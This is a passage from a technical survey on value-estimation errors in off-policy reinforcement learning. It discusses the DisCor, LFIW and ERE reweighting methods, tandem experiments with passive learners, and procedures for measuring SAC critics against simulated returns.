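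Old data were still useful in those states. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues trained networks on varying amounts of data from the current policy, or on samples from a replay buffer, and measured the Bellman error on the current policy's states and actions. The replay buffer gave the lowest error, even though much of its data came from other policies. They attribute this to less overfitting and better coverage.

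The runaway growth in values described in the previous section occurred in only 0.9% of the runs that used a network. Small networks more often settled on values much worse than the best they could represent, and larger networks largely avoided this.

### Corrective feedback with and without bootstrapping

*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) introduced the term "corrective feedback". Corrective feedback works most directly when each episode ends after a single action and its reward, because the recorded reward is then the whole target.

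Even then it corrects only overestimates, since the policy avoids actions that the critic underrates. SAC's randomness helps only when the gap is small. At a temperature of 0.2, an action rated 1 below its alternative has odds of about 1 to 148, and one rated 2 below has odds of about 1 to 22,000. If only underrated actions lead into a region, the agent may not return there for the rest of training.

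Bootstrapping can also keep an overestimate from being corrected. Suppose the critic values an action at 30 when its true value is about 10. The action earns no reward and leads to a state that the critic also values at 30. Even if the agent takes this action a thousand times, the target will be $0.99 \times 30 = 29.7$ each time. The recorded transitions are accurate, but the value of the next state is wrong. Correction has to start further along the path, where actual rewards show that the estimates are too high, and then work backwards one step per round.

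This works well enough if the agent keeps sampling the later states. It can fail if the agent rarely samples the states where the errors begin, often samples the states they spread to, and uses a network where updating one state's value changes the values of others.

### The seven-state tree

Kumar and colleagues show all three conditions in a tree with seven states: a root, two middle states and four leaves. One action leads to the left child and the other to the right child. At a leaf, the agent receives a reward and the episode ends. The states fall into two groups with shared features, so an update to one state also changes the estimates for the rest of its group. Learning then goes wrong as follows:

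1. Every episode passes through the root, one middle state and one leaf. If the policy acts at random, the agent visits the root four times as often as any single leaf. The leaves therefore have the least weight in training, and their errors shrink slowly.
2. Only at a leaf is the target a pure reward. The target for a middle state contains the estimate at a leaf, which is still wrong, so training copies the error into the middle state.
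3. The root copies the error from the middle state in the same way.
4. Fitting the root to a wrong target changes the other states in its group, including some whose values were correct. Their parents then use these newly wrong values as targets.

Shared features can carry an error from one branch of the tree to another. Suppose an action at the root and an action at one leaf have identical features, so the network always gives them the same value. Ignoring discounting, both are worth 10, and the network's estimate is correct. An overestimate elsewhere in the tree then raises the root action's target to 30. If the root action is visited four times as often as the leaf action, the best fit to the two targets is $(4 \times 30 + 1 \times 10)/5 = 26$. The leaf action's value is now 16 too high, and the next round will use that value to compute its parent's target, even if the agent has meanwhile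 corrected the original overestimate.

Training the leaves first, then the middle states and then the root avoids most of this. Almost every target is correct by the time the learner uses it, and the values settle within a few rounds.

The same effect appeared in a larger problem. Kumar and colleagues trained a network on a 16 by 16 maze, describing each square with a random vector and supplying every transition. After each round they compared the change in each state's error with how often the current policy visited that state. For long periods the two were positively correlated, so error tended to grow where the policy went most. In a comparison run that learned values directly, without bootstrapping, the correlation was negative until learning converged at around round 25. The positive correlation doesn't prove that the visits caused the errors, but it shows that visiting a state need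 not reduce the error there.

Their summary measure of error was

$$\mathcal{E}_k = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[\,|Q_k(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)|\,\big],$$

the average distance from the best policy's values, weighted by where the current policy goes. In one maze, training on the current policy's visits reduced this error quickly at first, but it then levelled off well above zero. Replay buffers got stuck less often, though the error sometimes jumped and the return fell with it. Because the comparison is with $Q^*$, this measure differs from calibration. A critic that is perfectly calibrated for a mediocre policy would still show an error.

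### The exponential lower bound

Kumar and colleagues also state a formal result for deeper trees. Take a full binary tree with $H$ levels and about $2^H$ states, in which one action at one bottom state pays 1 and everything else pays 0. Their theorem claims that Q-learning needs on the order of $\gamma^{-H}$ rounds to learn the right values, if it learns them at all. It makes these assumptions:

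- The critic is linear, with features that can represent $Q^*$ almost exactly, and its weights start near zero.
- The learner has every transition, and each round finds the exact best fit to the targets.
- The loss weights each pair by the visits of the current policy, or by the average visits of all policies so far.
- The policy gives every action at least some minimum probability $p$.

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 1{,}000$, the length of a full humanoid episode, $\gamma^{-H}$ is about 23,000. The proof contains a larger expression, $(\gamma(1-p))^{-H}$, which is roughly 500 million if $p = 0.01$. For a tree of 100 levels, the two values are 2.7 and 7.5.

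The proof in the 2020 preprint has a gap, however. One step needs an upper bound on the norm of an inverse matrix but uses the reciprocal of the original matrix's norm, which is a lower bound. The same argument would apply to a lookup table, yet a lookup table learns every value in this tree within $H$ rounds, whatever positive weights the loss uses. The seven-state example still shows how weighting by visits can slow learning, but this argument doesn't establish that the slowdown is exponential.

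### DisCor: less weight on doubtful targets

To train the leaves first, a learner has to know which targets are reliable. DisCor, short for "distribution correction", estimates this with an additional network $\Delta(s,a)$, which predicts how much error the critic has accumulated at a pair. For each transition drawn from the buffer, DisCor does the following:

1. It computes the usual critic target $y$.
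2. It trains the error network towards $|Q_\theta(s,a) - y| + \gamma\,\Delta(s',a')$, which is the current Bellman error plus the discounted error predicted for the next pair.
3. It multiplies the transition's critic loss by a weight proportional to

$$w(s,a) = \exp\!\big(-\gamma\,\Delta(s',a')/\tau\big).$$

The scale $\tau$ follows the average predicted error, so it needs little tuning. With $\tau = 10$, a transition whose next pair has a predicted error of 5 gets a weight of 0.61, and one with a predicted error of 50 gets 0.007. A transition that ends the episode has no next value to estimate, so it keeps the full weight of 1. Accurate values can then spread backwards from the ends of episodes, as in the tree. The actor's loss does not change.

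The error network can detect some mistakes that don't show up in the critic's loss. For the critic that was 50 too high everywhere, it would add up the small Bellman errors along the path and predict the full error of 50. It is less reliable when no policy in the buffer ever took the action $a'$ at $s'$, because neither the critic nor the error network has any training data for that pair. The predicted error may then be small where the real error is large, and the transition will keep enough weight to pass the error on. The tests that supply every transition can't reveal this weakness.

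In the small problems, DisCor generally produced better policies than replay, current-policy or Bellman-error weighting. A version that used the true error instead of the predicted error did better still, so part of DisCor's remaining shortfall comes from the network that predicts the error.

Kumar and colleagues then added DisCor to SAC and tested it on simulated robot arms from the Meta-World benchmark, with four random seeds per experiment. On most of six difficult tasks, such as hammering and inserting a peg, DisCor learned faster or succeeded more often than plain SAC. PER did poorly. When a single policy had to learn ten tasks together, DisCor's success rate was about 50% higher than SAC's. After 500,000 steps it had made real progress on seven of the ten tasks, compared with three for SAC.

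The benefit mostly disappeared on the standard simulated walking and running robots. The main text of *DisCor* reports a small, consistent gain, but its appendix describes the methods as roughly comparable, with DisCor ahead on the two-legged walker and SAC ahead on the four-legged "ant". Adding random noise to the rewards gave DisCor an advantage again.

### LFIW: more weight on the current policy's states

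Likelihood-free importance weighting (LFIW) changes the weights for a different reason. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Replay with Likelihood-free Importance Weights*, argue that an error in a state the policy often visits does more harm than the same error in a state it seldom visits. They prove that an exact update towards the bootstrapped targets shrinks the root-mean-square difference between any two value functions by a factor of $\gamma$ if the average follows the current policy's long-run visits, and that no other weighting guarantees this. (With discounted visits, which the paper uses in its definitions, the guaranteed factor is $\sqrt{\gamma}$.)

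The ideal weight is the density ratio between the current policy's visits and the buffer, which LFIW estimates from samples:

1. It keeps the usual buffer of a million transitions, and a second buffer with only the 10,000 most recent ones.
2. It trains a network $w_\psi(s,a)$ to tell the two buffers apart. The trained network's output approximates the density ratio.
3. It raises the output to the power $1/T$, with $T = 5$, and rescales the weights so that they average 1.
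4. It multiplies each transition's critic loss by its weight.

The power in the third step softens the weights. If one pair has a ratio of 1,000 and another 0.001, the unsoftened weights differ by a factor of a million and the softened weights by about 16. Sinha and colleagues tested learning without the softening ($T = 1$) in two tasks, and it was noticeably slower in both. Unlike Li and colleagues, they did not correct the actor's state weighting, because doing so brought little further improvement.

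Sinha and colleagues first tried the ideal weighting on a five-state chain with known values. It took 120 steps on average to bring the error in the value estimates below 1, compared with 182 for weighting by Bellman error. They weighted the error in the estimates by how often the current policy visits each state, which is the same measure the method is designed to reduce.

On the simulated humanoid, they also compared critic estimates with simulated returns, using 20 runs of each trained policy. The correlation between estimates and returns was 0.41 for plain SAC and 0.74 for SAC with LFIW. The rank correlations, which depend only on order, were 0.11 and 0.42. The estimates therefore followed the true differences in value more closely with LFIW. However, correlation does not measure whether all the estimates were too high or too low, and they tested each critic only on states that its own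 policy had reached.

### Emphasizing Recent Experience: newer data more often

A transition's age is a simpler guide to how closely it matches the current policy. Emphasizing Recent Experience (ERE), which Wang and Ross (2019) proposed in *Boosting Soft Actor-Critic*, needs no extra network. The agent first completes an episode of $K$ steps, then trains on $K$ batches. Batch number $k$ comes from only the most recent

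$$c_k = \max\big(N\,\eta^{\,1000k/K},\; c_{\min}\big)$$

transitions, where $N$ is the size of the buffer, $\eta$ is usually 0.996 and $c_{\min}$ prevents the range from becoming too small. With a buffer of one million and 1,000 batches, the first batch draws on almost the whole buffer and the last on the newest 18,000 transitions or so. The older half of the buffer drops out after about 173 batches. Over the whole phase, the program expects to draw the newest transition around 10,000 times as often as the oldest.

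The order of the batches also matters. Training on old data first keeps it from overwriting updates from newer data. When Wang and Ross reversed the order on the simulated ant, performance fell well below normal ERE but stayed above plain SAC. In their main tests, they gradually raised $\eta$ to 1 during training, which restores uniform sampling by the end.

Wang and Ross reported that ERE improved on SAC for all six robots they tested, with ten seeds each, although the gain on the simulated swimmer was negligible. Sinha and colleagues later reran ERE alongside LFIW with five seeds and obtained much weaker results for ERE. The table shows the change in return relative to plain SAC in the same study.

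| Robot | ERE, Wang and Ross | ERE, Sinha and colleagues | LFIW, Sinha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | +14% | −12% | +20% |
| Walker | +22% | −7% | 0% |
| Cheetah | +10% | +2% | +7% |
| Ant | +56% | +7% | +23% |
| Humanoid | +16% | +1% | +17% |

The columns use different measures. Wang and Ross averaged the return over the first 1.5 million steps, which favors fast learning, while Sinha and colleagues took the highest return reached within one million steps, or five million for the humanoid. The two studies also used different SAC programs. Even so, a method that raises the return on every robot in one study and lowers it on two in the next may depend heavily on such details. LFIW's gains on the ant and the humanoid were larger than the variation between seeds, but its gains on the hopper and the cheetah were not clearly larger. These LFIW results come from its developers.

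### Accuracy where the policy acts and accuracy elsewhere

LFIW and ERE make the critic more accurate in common states partly by training it less on rare ones. Suppose the critic must give states A and B the same estimate, though their true values are 100 and 60. A makes up 80% of the buffer and B 20%, but the current policy spends 99.9% of its time in A. The table shows the best fit under three weightings.

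| Critic weighting | Weight on B | Shared estimate | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 20% | 92.0 | −8.0 | +32.0 |
| Softened ratio ($T = 5$) | 7.7% | 96.9 | −3.1 | +36.9 |
| Full density ratio | 0.1% | 99.96 | −0.04 | +39.96 |

The policy acts mostly in A, so the heavier weightings will probably improve its return. However, an agent that starts in B has a worse estimate. The overestimate at B can also affect earlier choices, since stored transitions into B still use it as a target.

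Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough network could fit every target under any weighting. But training is finite and mixes updates from many states, so the network still learns more slowly in regions with little weight, and updates for other states can more easily disturb what it has learned there.

Wang and Ross saw a possible harm from neglecting old data when they trained plain SAC with buffers of different sizes. On the ant and the walker, agents with a buffer of only 100,000 transitions learned fastest for the first 750,000 steps, but then levelled off and fell behind agents with larger buffers. Wang and Ross suggest that the networks lost the ability to handle states no longer in the buffer. The results fit this explanation, but they measured only returns, and a small buffer also provides less varied data in general. ERE had a similar problem on the ant if $\eta$ stayed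 at 0.996 throughout. It learned faster early on but finished with a score of about 5,500, compared with 6,000 when sampling gradually became uniform.

DisCor weights transitions by how reliable their targets are, not by whether the current policy visits the state. It can give a rare state full weight if the target there is reliable, as at the end of an episode. If a state found only in the buffer leads to a doubtful value, DisCor lowers the weight of that transition, which protects earlier states from the error. However, the state then gets less training, and the doubtful value remains until better data arrive.

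None of these four studies measured how reweighting changed the critic's error in rarely visited states. Wang and Ross recorded returns, and Fu and colleagues compared weightings by return. Fu and colleagues also measured the largest error at any state-action pair, but only to compare networks of different sizes under uniform weighting. Kumar and colleagues averaged errors over the current policy's visits, which gives rare states almost no influence on the result. They could have reported errors separately for common and rare states in their small mazes, where the true values were known everywhere.

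Reweighting also can't supply outcomes that the buffer lacks. To get new evidence about a state that appears only in the buffer, the agent must return to it or a researcher must place the agent there in a simulator.

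## Experiments that hold the data fixed and change the learner

In states that are in the replay buffer but that the current policy rarely visits, SAC has to learn from the outcomes of older policies' actions. Researchers have isolated this condition by training two agents on the same data while letting only one of them collect it. The other agent has to learn about every state from actions it didn't choose, as SAC's current policy does in the states it rarely visits.

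### Two actor-critic agents and one stream of data

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term "extrapolation error" and reported an early test of this kind. It used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an older relative of SAC with a single critic, no entropy bonus and a policy that gives one fixed action per state. The main task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An agent that never acted in the simulator during training learned from one of three kinds of data.

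| Condition | Data | Result for the agent that only learned |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All transitions from another agent's training run of a million steps, with strong exploration noise (0.5) | Much lower return than the other agent, highly unstable values |
| Concurrent | The growing buffer of an agent training at the same time, with weaker noise (0.1) | Lower return in every trial, diverging values |
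| Imitation | A million transitions from a trained expert | Failed to learn, rapidly diverging values |

The concurrent condition is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and buffer, yet only the agent that collected the data had stable value estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the small differences between two untrained policies are enough to start the failure. Only the agent collecting the data receives corrective feedback when it overrates an action.

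In the imitation experiment, the expert's data showed only good behaviour and contained almost no evidence that other actions were worse. The learner soon overrated some of those other actions and switched to them.

A two-state example from the same paper shows how small a harmful error can be. Action $b$ in state 0 earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 1. Action $a$ in state 1 earns nothing and leads back to state 0. The best policy alternates between these actions, and the data contain only these two transitions. The learner estimates an action's value from recorded examples of that action in similar states. Since it has only one example of each action, it gives an action the same value in both states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it values $b$ at 50.25 and $a$ at 49.75, which are correct for the recorded pairs. In state 1 it therefore picks $b$, which keeps it there without reward. Under the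 best policy, $b$ in state 1 would be worth 49.25, so the learner overestimates it by only 1. Because of that error, the agent earns at most one reward in total instead of one every other step.

Two further tests support this explanation. Fujimoto and colleagues built BCQ, an algorithm that chooses only among actions similar to the recorded ones, after adjusting them slightly. Its value estimates stayed stable, and in every task it matched or beat the policy that had collected the data. When they allowed larger adjustments on the expert data, performance dropped and the value estimates became less stable. They also trained DDPG on 5,000 steps of random actions in two very simple tasks, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm. DDPG learned both tasks, so data from a very different policy can be sufficient if they cover the problem well.

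### The tandem experiment

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed the concurrent condition into a method for separating possible causes. In their *tandem* setup, an *active* agent acts and learns as usual, while a *passive* agent starts from different random weights and trains on the same batches in the same order. The passive agent acts only during evaluation.

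Most of their experiments used Atari video games and Double-DQN, a form of Q-learning. Its network outputs a value for each action, and the number of actions ranges from three in Pong to 18 in other games. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, called the *greedy* action, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it acts at random. Training lasted 200 million steps.

Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were sufficient for the active one. This happened across 57 Atari games, in simple control tasks, in a set of miniature games and with a more complex agent that has a memory. The two networks gave similar values to the active agent's greedy actions but less similar values to other actions. After 100 million steps, the networks' greedy actions differed in more than 75% of the states in the buffer, on average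 across the 57 games.

Small errors can cause disagreement this frequent. Suppose the best action is worth 100 and the network estimates this correctly, while each alternative is worth 95 and its estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. A single alternative has a 16% chance of looking better than the best action. The chance that at least one looks better is 29% with two alternatives and 95% with 17. SAC's actor searches a continuous range of actions, which gives it many opportunities to find an overrated one.

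Some of the disagreement is harmless, because in many game states the choice of action hardly matters. This is especially true of Pong, where passive agents did relatively well. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew as training went on. Ostrovski and colleagues describe these comparisons as informal observations.

### Replacing the bootstrapped targets

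To test whether bootstrapping caused the failure, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent parts of the active agent's targets. In Double-DQN, one network chooses the next action and a slower copy evaluates it:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\bar Q_{\text{evaluate}}\big(s',\,\arg\max_{a'} Q_{\text{choose}}(s',a')\big).$$

The active or the passive agent's network can fill each of the two roles, which gives four versions. The table compares the passive network's values with the active network's.

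| Network that evaluates | Network that chooses | Passive network's values | Passive agent's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Passive | Too high | Far below the active agent |
| Active | Passive | Almost no overestimation | Slightly better, still far below |
| Passive | Active | Too low | Slightly better, still far below |
| Active | Active | No overestimation | Slightly better, still far below |

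In the last version, both networks trained on the same batches towards the same targets, yet the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore explains much of the overestimation but little of the poor performance. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but is not its main cause.

The passive policy gets much lower returns than the active one, so comparing the passive network's values with the active network's does not test calibration. If the active network's values are about right for the active policy, a passive network with the same values overestimates its own policy's returns.

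More recent evidence points to a larger role for bootstrapping in the accuracy of SAC-based critics. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained a passive critic on targets from a main critic, varied the size of each, and measured the Bellman error on held-out transitions. The error was high for passive critics of every size when the main critic was small, but when the main critic was large, passive critics did well even if they were smaller.

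The two results are compatible. Poor targets reduce a critic's accuracy, but good targets for recorded actions don't determine the values of unrecorded ones. The 2025 test also didn't measure a policy's return, and it didn't measure errors in rare states because the held-out transitions came from the same distribution as the training data.

### Changing what the data cover

If missing actions are the cause, data with more varied actions should help the passive agent. When Ostrovski and colleagues raised the active agent's probability of acting at random, the passive agent's score rose substantially as a fraction of the active agent's. Having the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose made no real difference. This kind of randomness adds variation to the data but few new kinds of action.

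A larger buffer for the passive agent also helped somewhat, but it mostly delayed the decline, and the agent eventually fell well behind again. Giving the passive agent more updates on the same data made it perform worse, so too little training was not the cause.

### Changing how the network generalises

Ostrovski and colleagues next trained the passive network to copy the active network's values for every action, including those not in the data. This greatly reduced the performance gap between the networks and closed it in some games. Using the same targets as the active network for only the recorded actions had barely helped, so much of the difficulty must lie in the other actions. In a few games a gap remained even when the passive network had targets for every action, which suggests that small copying errors can also harm a policy.

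The performance gap also depended on the network's shape. In simple control tasks, wider networks reduced it and deeper ones increased it. (One sentence in the paper's appendix says the opposite, probably by mistake, since it also describes the results as similar to those in the main text.) The suggested explanation is that wide networks can more easily treat different actions differently, while deep ones may tend to learn overly simple functions.

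Sharing layers had a stronger effect. The Atari networks had five layers, and the passive agent performed better the more of them it shared with the active agent. It performed as well as the active agent when it trained only the final linear layer itself. The shared layers determined which states the network represented as similar, so the passive agent had fewer ways to generalise wrongly.

Later work only partly supports the idea that width helps. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues found that wider critics had lower errors on held-out transitions. But *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that neither a better architecture nor a better training method alone was enough to make very large critics work well. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that simply widening or deepening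 a value network often reduces performance, and that overfitting and instability in critics trained on replay data are still not fully resolved.

### Good agents that decay on their own data

In the tandem setup, the passive agent starts from scratch, so its failure might come from early differences that grow during training. The *forked tandem* setup rules this out. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent normally for part of the 200 million steps, then made a passive copy with identical weights. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data.

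The frozen policy that generated these data was identical to the copy's starting policy, yet the copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. When the copy trained on the final replay buffer, now held fixed, its performance declined similarly but more slowly. That buffer held a million transitions from many versions of the policy, whereas the frozen policy produced unlimited data with little variety. The decline also slowed when the frozen policy took more random actions.

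*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested algorithms on data collected by a single policy. Standard off-policy algorithms did poorly, and even algorithms designed for fixed datasets failed to beat the policy that had collected the data.

To check whether the maximum in Q-learning's targets caused the decay by selecting overestimates, Ostrovski and colleagues replaced Q-learning with two methods that only evaluate the frozen policy:

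- *SARSA* uses the action that the frozen policy actually took next, so its target is $r + \gamma\,\bar Q(s',a')$ with a recorded $a'$ and no maximum.
- *Monte Carlo regression* trains the network directly on the discounted returns recorded in the data, with no value estimates in its targets.

Performance collapsed in both versions. In the Monte Carlo version, the network's average error on the frozen policy's data became small. The agent acted greedily on the learned values, and if those values had been exact for every action, it would have done at least as well as the frozen policy. The harmful errors were therefore in actions that the frozen policy rarely took. A network trained on the same regression from new random weights also reached a low error on the data, but its policy never did better than random play.

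These results show that a critic can be accurate on the data and still mislead a policy, even without bootstrapping. They also show that on-policy data can't fully prevent this, because such data support accurate values for the actions the policy takes now, but improving the policy requires comparing those actions with ones it might take next.

### How much of an agent's own data it needs

To find out how much interaction would prevent the failure, Ostrovski and colleagues let both agents play and fill separate buffers, and trained the passive agent on batches drawn from both. The passive agent did much better when its own data made up 10% to 20% of each batch, and the performance gap disappeared at 50%. Because the passive agent played throughout, even the 10% batches drew on a large, constantly renewed supply of its own experience.

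In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter version of the tandem experiment and extended it to SAC. Their active agent played 90% of the episodes and the passive agent 10%, and both trained on identical batches from one shared buffer. The passive agent still did considerably worse, both with Double-DQN on 55 Atari games and with SAC on simulated robots. This is the closest test of the tandem result for SAC, although the robot experiments used a buffer of only 200,000 transitions because the effect is clearer with small buffers.

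They also trained groups of ten SAC agents that shared their data, so each agent collected a tenth of the data it learned from. On three of four robots, the individual agents did worse than a single SAC agent with the same total amount of data. A larger replay buffer reduced this gap on the humanoid and the walker but did not remove it on the ant. In the four Atari games where they varied the buffer size, a larger buffer mostly did not help.

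Another of their tests qualifies the 50% result. They changed the sampling in the ten-agent Atari groups so that at least half of each agent's training data were its own, but this did not reduce the loss. Each agent had still collected only a tenth of the buffer, so raising its share of the training data from 10% to 55% only drew each of its transitions 5.5 times as often, without adding new outcomes. In the tandem test, the agent whose training data were 50% its own had a full buffer of its own, which may explain the difference.

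Lin and colleagues had more success when they gave each agent's critic extra outputs that learn the value functions of the other agents. The actor ignores these outputs, but learning them forces the critic's internal layers to represent differences that matter to several policies. On the humanoid with the small buffer, this reduced the shortfall of individual agents from roughly 3,000 points of return to about 500.

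### From wrong action values to unfamiliar states

Most of these learners choose among discrete actions, and the errors that the tandem experiments identify are in rarely taken actions, often in states that the data cover well. They become a problem of rarely visited states when the agent acts on them:

1. In a familiar state, the agent overrates an action that the data contain seldom or never.
2. It takes that action and reaches a state slightly outside the data.
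3. There, the values and the policy depend more on generalisation, so another poor choice is more likely.
4. Each further mistake can take the agent further away, unless it happens to return to familiar states.

Ostrovski and colleagues emphasise that this drift can happen even after training has finished and the values have stopped changing. How much time an agent spends in unfamiliar states depends on its ability to recover. If it leaves familiar states with probability 0.01 per step and returns with probability $q$ per step, then in the long run it spends a fraction $0.01/(0.01+q)$ of its time in unfamiliar states. This is about 2% if $q = 0.5$, 50% if $q = 0.01$, and 100% if the agent can never return.

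Corrective feedback partly protects an ordinary SAC agent from this drift. The protection is weaker in states that appear only in the replay buffer, because the agent gets little practice at returning from them.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, measured the drift directly. They used DreamerV3, an actor-critic method that trains its policy on sequences generated by a learned model of the environment, and tested it on 31 tasks with three seeds each. They trained an active agent, a tandem agent, and a "passive" agent that could sample the active agent's full final buffer from the start. The tandem and passive agents, which collected no training data of their own, generally did worse than the active agent, and the learned model's prediction errors were much larger on the states they visited.

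Chen and colleagues counted how many visits the buffer held for each part of a maze that an agent passed through. The median was 650 visits for the active agent's path, 54.5 for the passive agent's and 37 for the tandem agent's. The passive and tandem agents did not reach the goal. They sometimes returned to familiar parts of the maze, but their policies led them away again.

Prediction errors were only part of the cause of the tandem agent's poor performance. When it used an exact copy of the active agent's model at every step of training, it performed almost normally on a one-legged hopping task but still much worse than normal on a four-legged robot, so the policy's own training must also have contributed. These measurements cover the model and the visited states, but not how far the critic's values were from the agent's actual returns.

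A small amount of the agent's own data helped here too. The passive agent largely recovered when it collected 2,000 steps for every 20,000 steps of training, or 10%. A version that collected data only when the model's errors on new episodes were unusually large needed 5.67% on average. Data that covered more states could partly replace this interaction. Passive agents matched normal training on some tasks when they trained on data from an agent that sought out situations its model predicted poorly. On two hard tasks, this exploration data worked much worse than task data because many of the recorded paths had little to do with the task. A mixture of exploration and task reward did better on the harder of the tasks where it was tried.

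## Measuring the critic against simulated returns

Checking a critic against simulated returns avoids the main weakness of Bellman error, which uses one value estimate to check another.

### The measuring procedure

The following steps measure a SAC critic's calibration separately in common and rare states:

1. Freeze the networks and save complete simulator states of each kind. New episodes of the current policy supply the states that it visits. Old transitions that resemble nothing in those episodes supply buffer-only states. Other agents' runs can supply unseen states, provided that the buffer holds nothing similar.
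2. Reset the simulator to a saved state $s_0$, sample an action $a_0$ from the policy and record the critic's estimate $Q_\theta(s_0,a_0)$.
3. Take that action, continue with the policy for $T$ steps in total, and compute

$$G = r_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(r_t - \alpha\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big).$$

4. Repeat from the same state. The average estimate minus the average of $G$ approximates the signed gap $\Delta(s_0)$.

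Replay buffers usually store the agent's observations, which may lack details that the simulator needs to restore a state. The researcher therefore has to save the full simulator states during training.

The entropy terms can be large. For a robot with 17 action dimensions, SAC usually targets an average entropy of −17 (entropy can be negative when actions are continuous). At a temperature of 0.2, this adds −3.4 per step, or about −337 to the discounted sum. If the researcher left these terms out of the simulated returns, a perfectly calibrated critic would look 337 too low.

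Time limits can cause a similar mistake. Many benchmarks stop an episode after 1,000 steps even though the robot could continue, and a critic that bootstraps past this limit also counts the later rewards. Suppose the agent earns 5 per step and the saved state comes from step 950. If the simulator restores the clock too, the run stops after 50 steps with a discounted sum of about 198, while the correct estimate is 500. Resetting the clock and letting the run continue fixes this. Stopping after 500 steps leaves out about 3.3 of the discounted sum, and stopping after 1,000 leaves out about 0.02. A fall that ends the episode in training should still end the run.

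The number of runs needed depends on how much the returns vary. If their standard deviation is 100, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of about 22, and the average of 1,000 runs about 3. This noise cancels out in signed errors averaged over many states, but not in absolute errors. With 20 runs per state, a perfect critic would appear to have an average absolute error of about 18. Squared errors can be corrected by splitting the runs from each state into two halves, computing the critic's error against each half, and multiplying the two errors. On average, the product equals the true squared error.

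Researchers should report both signed and absolute errors for each kind of state, because a single average over visited states can hide large errors in rare ones.

Returns recorded in the buffer can't replace new runs, because older policies chose the later actions. Kleuker and colleagues note that the resulting bias depends on how old the recording is.

Researchers also choose different starting states. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced TD3, averaged returns over 1,000 episodes started from states sampled from the replay buffer. It found clear overestimation in DDPG, and much less when the learner used the smaller of two critics' estimates. Averaging so many episodes gives a precise figure for the buffer as a whole, but states the current policy rarely visits contribute little to that figure if they are a small part of the buffer.

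Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, used the task's normal starting states instead. They argue that the buffer's states don't match the current policy, and that overestimation is easier to see at the start because errors accumulate there through bootstrapping. But every episode begins in one of these states, so they are among those visited most often. An error measured there may come from rarely visited states later in the episode, and the measurement can't show where it originated.

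### Unfamiliar actions at stored states

Voelcker and colleagues used resets to separate unfamiliar actions from unfamiliar states. They trained a TD3 agent to make a simulated dog walk, and set aside about 5% of its transitions for testing. At regular intervals, they computed the critic's loss on three kinds of data:

- transitions used in training;
- the held-out transitions, with their recorded actions;
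- the held-out states with actions from the current policy. For these, they reset the simulator to each state, took the new action and recorded the real reward and next state.

The loss was higher on the held-out transitions than on the training data, and higher still on the current policy's actions. The held-out and current-policy tests used the same states, so the second increase must come from the actions. The agent already took the minimum of two critics and used a network design meant to prevent runaway values, so these measures were not enough to make the critic generalise well.

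This test covers only one step, so like any measure of Bellman error, it can miss a large error that all states share. The loss also doesn't show whether the critic's estimates are too high or too low. Voelcker and colleagues averaged over all the held-out states, which came from many past policies. The unfamiliar actions may cause larger errors in buffer-only states, where the current policy is likely to differ most from the one that collected the data, but the published averages can't be used to check this.

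### More updates for each environment step

To see whether the critic overestimated or underestimated returns, Voelcker and colleagues compared its values with the agent's returns at update-to-data ratios of 1, 8 and 16. Overestimation grew with the ratio, was strongest early in training and took a long time to fade. The values did not diverge completely, which the researchers attribute to the constant supply of new data. The critic's design also limited its output to a fixed range.

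Repeated updates can turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose that in each round of fitting, the actor finds an action whose value the critic overrates by an additional 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first round passes back an error of 0.99, the second adds $0.99^2$, and so on. The total is about 9.5 after 10 rounds and 79 after 160, and it approaches 99. SAC's target networks change slowly, so a real update has much less effect than a full round, but a higher update-to-data ratio still lets more of this bias build up before new outcomes can correct it.

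Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, studied an extreme case with SAC. Their agent collected 1,000 random transitions in a task where a simulated finger spins an object, then trained for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates without new data before continuing as usual. The critic's average value estimate started at a reasonable level, then grew far beyond 100, the highest true value possible in the task without the entropy bonus. Longer training on the fixed data led to larger estimates and lower returns afterwards. Most agents could still recover, but they needed many new samples to unlearn the estimates.

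The critic gave these enormous values to states and actions in its training data, so it was failing to fit even that data, unlike an ordinary overfitted network, which is accurate on its training data and wrong elsewhere. Hussing and colleagues suspected that the critic's overestimates for unseen actions started the growth and that the optimiser's momentum then amplified it. To test the first part, they added a penalty that kept the policy's actions close to the recorded ones. The values grew much less, but the problem didn't disappear.

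The values of five SAC agents also diverged in normal training on a simulated humanoid with 32 updates per step. This happened at unpredictable times, including late in training, and the critic's loss rose with the values. Hussing and colleagues conjecture that the cause is poor coverage of states and actions, not simply the small amount of data at the start. The values diverged in both settings even though SAC used the smaller of two critics' estimates.

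### Replacing 5% of each batch with model-generated data

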